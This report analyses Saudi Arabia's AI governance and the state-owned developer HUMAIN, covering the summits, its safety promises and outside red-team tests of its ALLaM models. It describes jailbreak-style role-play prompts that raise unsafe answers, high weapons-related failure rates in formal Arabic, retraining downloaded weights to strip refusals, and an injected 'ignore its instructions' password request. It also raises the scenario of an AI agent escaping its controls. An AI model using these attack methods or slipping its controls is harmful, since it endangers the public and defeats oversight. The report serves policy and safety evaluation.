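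At the first summit, in October 2020, SDAIA launched the national strategy for data and AI. At the second, in September 2022, it released the draft AI Ethics Principles for consultation. That release is probably the summits' most important contribution to safety so far, because the final principles apply to HUMAIN, although they are voluntary.

The third summit, from 10 to 12 September 2024, ended with agreements between SDAIA and Saudi and foreign organisations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SDAIA Concludes GAIN Summit in Riyadh with Local, Int’l Agreements*. The Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World was also launched there. SDAIA developed it with ICESCO, an organisation through which Muslim-majority countries cooperate on education, science and culture. The charter is a statement of ethical principles. It could influence how developers think an Arabic chatbot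 should handle religion and culture, but it is not a law and gives HUMAIN no enforceable duties.

Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia to host fourth Global AI Summit in 2026* (2025) reported that the fourth summit was due to run from 15 to 17 September 2026, under the Crown Prince's patronage. SDAIA was organising it in partnership with HUMAIN. Joint events are ordinary promotion for a national technology company, but SDAIA was also the authority that would have to investigate HUMAIN.

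On 6 August 2026, less than six weeks before the opening, SDAIA postponed the summit to 7–9 September 2027. SDAIA said the summit's international partners had jointly asked for more time to discuss the programme because AI was developing so quickly, according to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026). It also expected the new date to let more policymakers, companies and researchers take part, as MENA Startup Digest's *SDAIA Reschedules Fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* reported.

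Outsiders cannot easily check this explanation. A scheduling conflict may also have contributed, because SDAIA was due to host a UNESCO forum in Riyadh that overlapped with all three days of the summit.

### The UNESCO forum of September 2026

SDAIA and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, held the fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI from 14 to 17 September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026). The head of SDAIA urged participants to turn shared principles into action, according to the headline of Hassan's *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum* (2026).

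It is unclear whether the participants agreed on an outcome document or whether HUMAIN took part. Such a document would probably not bind the company, because UNESCO's work on AI ethics is based on a recommendation that its member states adopted in 2021. That recommendation leaves each government to decide what to put into law.

### Influence or image

The case for Saudi Arabia's AI diplomacy is that officials who regularly attend these meetings learn from them and gain a say in what others do. At Bletchley, Alghamdi met British and Dutch ministers, Singapore's communications minister and a senior UNESCO official, with whom he discussed UNESCO's recommendation and the kingdom's own work on AI ethics. Riyadh also has an AI ethics research centre, ICAIRE, that works under UNESCO's auspices. ICAIRE regarded the 2026 forum as confirming the kingdom's standing as an active partner in AI governance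 (Hassan, 2026, *Riyadh hosting UNESCO Global Forum affirms its advanced standing*), but as a Saudi institution it is not a neutral judge.

SDAIA's own rules provide better evidence. UNESCO's recommendation states that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles contain the same rule. SDAIA probably took this rule, one of the clearest in Saudi Arabia's domestic guidance, from the UNESCO recommendation, even though the recommendation has no legal force.

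That example also supports the critics, since the rule is still voluntary in Saudi Arabia. A government can gain a reputation for responsible AI by hosting a forum or endorsing a declaration, and lose almost nothing if it then does little at home. Other governments rarely challenge this. France's finance minister, for example, thought the Bletchley summit was the wrong place to examine the signatories' human rights records, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 10 nations and EU recommit to safe inclusive AI*.

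The Gulf Centre for Human Rights, which campaigns for activists and journalists in the region, has made this criticism of HUMAIN by name. It wrote in July 2025 that large language models affect what people can find out and how they understand events, and that people can use them for smear campaigns. It argued that investment in HUMAIN without proper human rights checks and clear safeguards would "further restrict the online civic space". It also worried that governments would use AI to strengthen the surveillance tools they already use against activists and journalists, and objected to international cooperation on AI without human rights commitments.

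The group gave no example of HUMAIN doing any of this, and the company was only two months old when it wrote. It was predicting from the record of governments in the region. The concern is still reasonable for a state-owned chatbot, because the same government controls the company and can decide what counts as acceptable speech. The frontier AI declarations offer little protection against this. They mention human rights but concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a model could pass every test for those dangers while still helping officials monitor critics.

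The group's article contains no reply from the Saudi government or HUMAIN. Saudi officials' general position, as Al-Otaibi stated it at the UN, is that AI needs human oversight and openness about its risks.

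## What HUMAIN itself has promised about safety

HUMAIN has promised to obey Saudi data law, to run its chatbot on machines inside the kingdom and to make ALLaM fit Arab and Islamic culture. None of these promises commits it to testing its models for dangerous capabilities. It is not on the lists of companies that signed the two main international pledges on frontier AI, the Seoul commitments of 2024 and the Paris Call of 2026. It does have binding duties to the United States, which attached security conditions to HUMAIN's supply of advanced chips.

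### Privacy, hosting and culture

The most specific promises date from 25 August 2025, when HUMAIN launched HUMAIN Chat. HUMAIN (2025) advertised "Full compliance with Saudi PDPL" and said that the service ran entirely on its own infrastructure in Saudi Arabia. The promise of compliance adds little, because the PDPL already binds the company. Local hosting keeps conversations out of foreign data centres, which will reassure a ministry or a bank. It is less reassuring for a user whose main worry is the Saudi state, because the state controls the company that holds the data.

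HUMAIN also tells users that the chatbot improves the more they use it. If that means training on their conversations, the company needs a legal basis under the PDPL, and a later model might repeat private details from them. The launch announcement does not explain what HUMAIN does with the conversations.

HUMAIN says that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine ALLaM 34B, giving it "deep alignment" with Islamic and Middle Eastern culture. But AI safety researchers normally use "alignment" to mean that a model does what its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. A model that handles religious questions tactfully could still explain how to make a nerve agent.

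The remaining claims are too vague to check. HUMAIN refers to "responsible design" in its launch announcement and to "ethical data acquisition" on its product page, where it doesn't say what would count as unethical. At the launch, chief executive Tareq Amin talked about technical quality and cultural authenticity. HUMAIN also says the Canadian developer Cohere verified that ALLaM leads Arabic models built in the Arab world, but Cohere used MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

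None of these claims covers dangerous capabilities, which a developer would normally address in a frontier safety framework. Four web searches on 6 December 2026 found no such framework from HUMAIN, and no terms of use, privacy policy, acceptable-use policy or responsible-AI page. The searches did not include browsing HUMAIN's own site, so the company may have published any of these documents. It almost certainly has a privacy policy, because Apple and Google require one for apps in their stores.

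An acceptable-use policy would be the most informative of these documents, because it would show what HUMAIN forbids customers to do with its models and chips.

### What HUMAIN tells developers

Anyone can download ALLaM 7B, the smaller model, from HUMAIN's Hugging Face account. Its documentation warns that the model can give incorrect or biased answers and that "Developers must conduct thorough safety evaluations" before using it. The documentation also describes ALLaM as one component of a larger system, to which developers should add their own safety measures.

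This is partly fair. A hospital that builds a medical assistant knows more about its patients than HUMAIN does. But HUMAIN and SDAIA know far more about the training data, and a small firm is unlikely to have anyone who can test a model for weapons knowledge. The documentation gives such a firm little help. It reports many scores for school exams, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, plus English tests of truthfulness and moral judgement, but no test of dangerous capabilities.

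HUMAIN also cannot take the model back once someone has downloaded the weights. That person can run the model on their own machine, retrain it to remove its refusals and ignore any later warning.

### How ALLaM performs in outside tests

Researchers have put harmful requests to ALLaM in three published tests. Only the smallest of them covered ALLaM 34B, the model behind HUMAIN Chat.

| Test | Version | Design | Main result |
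|---|---|---|---|
| ASAS | ALLaM 7B Preview | 801 prompts that people wrote to provoke bad answers; human raters | 58% of answers safe |
| SalamahBench | ALLaM 2 7B | 8,270 harmful prompts in six varieties of Arabic; an AI model as judge | 4.4% of answers unsafe or controversial |
| HUMAIN Chat test | ALLaM 34B | 23 prompts, each run five times, only some about safety; AI models as judges | 4.54 out of 5 on safety prompts |

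The first two results look contradictory because they come from very different tests. In *Redteaming Leading Arabic LLMs with ASAS* (Abed, Khan and colleagues, 2026), experts tried to get the worst answers they could and kept the prompts that worked best, so ordinary users would see far fewer unsafe answers than the 42% in this test. ALLaM had the second-highest share of safe answers among seven models, behind Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 68% and slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 54%. It did worst when the testers put a request inside a story or role-play, giving unsafe answers 70% of the time.

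The ASAS score also combines different topics, with a quarter of the prompts concerning Islamic and Arab culture and fewer than 6% concerning guns and illegal weapons. The test is not fully independent, because three of its five authors also co-wrote the original ALLaM paper. That could have made them lenient, or better at finding the model's weak points.

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) instead used a fixed set of prompts, each written in formal Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan Arabic, for a total of 49,620 requests. ALLaM 2 had the lowest rate of bad answers among the three Arabic models that went through the full test, below Fanar 2 (9.2%) and Karnak 1 (19.8%).

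A company that looked only at ALLaM 2's average would miss a serious weakness. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the model gave an unsafe or controversial answer 19.5% of the time in formal Arabic, compared with 10.4% in Saudi Arabic and 7.4% in Egyptian. It is odd for a model to be least safe in the formal language. Qwen 3.8 27B, a larger Chinese model that was not built specially for Arabic, gave such answers in formal Arabic an average of 1.3% of the time across the eleven types of harm, against 7.4% for ALLaM 2.

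These figures depend on the AI judge, which agreed with human reviewers on 84.7% of a sample of 1,440 answers. That agreement is high enough to find a weak category, but small differences between models mean little.

ALLaM 34B has had a much lighter test. In August 2025, *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* put 23 prompts to HUMAIN Chat and had three AI models score the answers. The score of 4.54 for safety prompts is an average that also counts accuracy, fluency and following instructions, so a well-written answer raises it. One of the prompts asked ALLaM to name the first person to live in the future and to admit if it did not know. ALLaM correctly said it did not know, but the prompt does not test how it handles requests about weapons or cyberattacks. The model also refused a request to ignore its instructions and produce a secret password.

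The three tests measured whether ALLaM would answer, not whether its answers could help an attacker. If a model agrees to explain a weapon and gets the chemistry wrong, its safety training has failed but the danger is small. Measuring that danger requires experts to check whether the answers would work, or an experiment that compares people who have the model's help with people who don't.

### The Seoul company commitments

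Other developers have promised to do this kind of testing. On 21 May 2024, at the start of the Seoul summit, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. These commitments are separate from the ministerial statement, which Saudi Arabia joined the next day.

The companies undertook to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy, each company would:

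- assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, where appropriate, before and during training
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check how close its models are to them
- explain how it would keep the risk below those thresholds
- refuse to develop or release a model at all if it could not do so

They also promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. The commitments are useful mainly because outsiders can read a company's published framework and complain when the company departs from it.

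Two Gulf developers signed the pledge, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, both from Abu Dhabi (Stickings, 2024, *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge*). G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists a Frontier AI Safety Framework among the company's policies. G42, HUMAIN's nearest regional rival, has therefore already taken the steps HUMAIN would need to take, and it signed when its own Arabic models were well behind the best American ones.

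HUMAIN did not exist in 2024, so it could not have been on the original list. Companies could join later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added some on 7 February 2025, three months before HUMAIN's launch. The page had not been updated again by June 2026. HUMAIN could still adopt the commitments without being on the list.

One part of the commitments would work poorly for HUMAIN. Signatories agree to give trusted outsiders, including their home government, details that they cannot publish. This provides an outside check on most companies, but HUMAIN would be reporting to its owner, so its framework would need a reviewer who does not answer to the Saudi state.

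### The Paris Call

HUMAIN was 18 months old by November 2026 and could have signed the Paris Call at the start, but it did not. The Government of the Netherlands lists nine companies that signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI, and Stanciuc adds a tenth, Sakana AI. Google and Meta did not sign either, so HUMAIN's absence is weak evidence that it objects to the contents.

Signing would have committed HUMAIN to more than it has promised so far. Besides disclosing known risks and keeping the ability to shut models down, developers committed to clear internal responsibility for safety, with adequate resources and independent oversight. They recognised the need for reporting lines that protect their researchers. They also acknowledged the danger of people removing a model's safeguards. This risk applies to HUMAIN because it lets anyone download ALLaM 7B. Hugging Face, which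 hosts the download, is a signatory.

Companies and governments both agreed to share information about serious incidents. HUMAIN has made no equivalent promise in its launch material, though other developers would want to know quickly if an AI agent escaped its controls in a HUMAIN data centre.

### The American chip licence

HUMAIN's obligations to the United States have more force. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department authorised it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which are among the most powerful available for training AI. The approval depends on HUMAIN meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

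The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export licences and checks compliance. If a company breaks the terms, the bureau can revoke the licence, refuse further exports and impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction. For an order of this size, that limit is far higher than the PDPL's maximum fine. Unlike HUMAIN's Saudi supervisors, the bureau also answers to a different government from the company.

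The public knows very little about the terms. The phrase about security and reporting does not specify what HUMAIN must report, how often, or whether American inspectors may enter its data centres. US export law lets the government keep such details confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether HUMAIN is complying.

In 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and Aramco joined the organisations allowed to use HUMAIN's American hardware. Security conditions on chip exports are usually meant to control who can use the hardware, by preventing users barred by the US government, especially in China, from obtaining it or accessing it remotely. A pledge to keep Chinese equipment out of the data centres would serve the same purpose.

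The guards, access controls and good cybersecurity that protect chips also make it harder to steal a model's weights, which is important for model safety. But a company could account for every chip and still use them to train a model that helps people make weapons. The licence would address that only if its unpublished terms covered what customers train, and there is no public sign that they do.

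### Does a company behind the frontier need a framework?

HUMAIN has a reasonable case for doing without a frontier safety framework. The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and ALLaM 34B is far less capable than those. Anyone who wanted an AI's help with an attack could download a stronger Chinese model for free. Testing ALLaM for the most extreme capabilities would take money and skilled staff, and would probably find none. HUMAIN would probably do more good by fixing the problems that SalamahBench found in answers about weapons.

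This argument is convincing for ALLaM as it stands, but a framework could be short and take little work. HUMAIN could promise to run the full tests once a model passed a certain score or used a certain amount of computing power in training, and it would have to do almost nothing until then. The promise is easiest to make now, before the company has a finished model and a launch date, which would give it a reason to set the threshold higher.

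The case is much weaker for the data centres, where a partner such as xAI could train far more capable models than ALLaM. xAI promised to test its own models when it signed the Seoul commitments, and it would be wasteful for HUMAIN to repeat every test. But only HUMAIN, as the landlord, can find out who is renting a very large cluster, ask for that customer's safety framework before switching the cluster on, and cut the power if the customer loses control of a model. It could write all three into its contracts, so that a customer that never signed anything at Seoul would still face at least one safety requirement.

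Agents weaken the case further, because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on what its owner lets it access. A weak model with access to a ministry's payment system can do more damage than a strong one that only answers questions. HUMAIN sells HUMAIN ONE for building and governing agents, and says on its product page that it will offer a service for customising agents with "role based access", which limits each agent to certain data and tools. HUMAIN could turn this useful control into a safety promise by stating which actions always need a person's approval, how quickly a customer can stop an agent, and whom HUMAIN will tell when one goes wrong.
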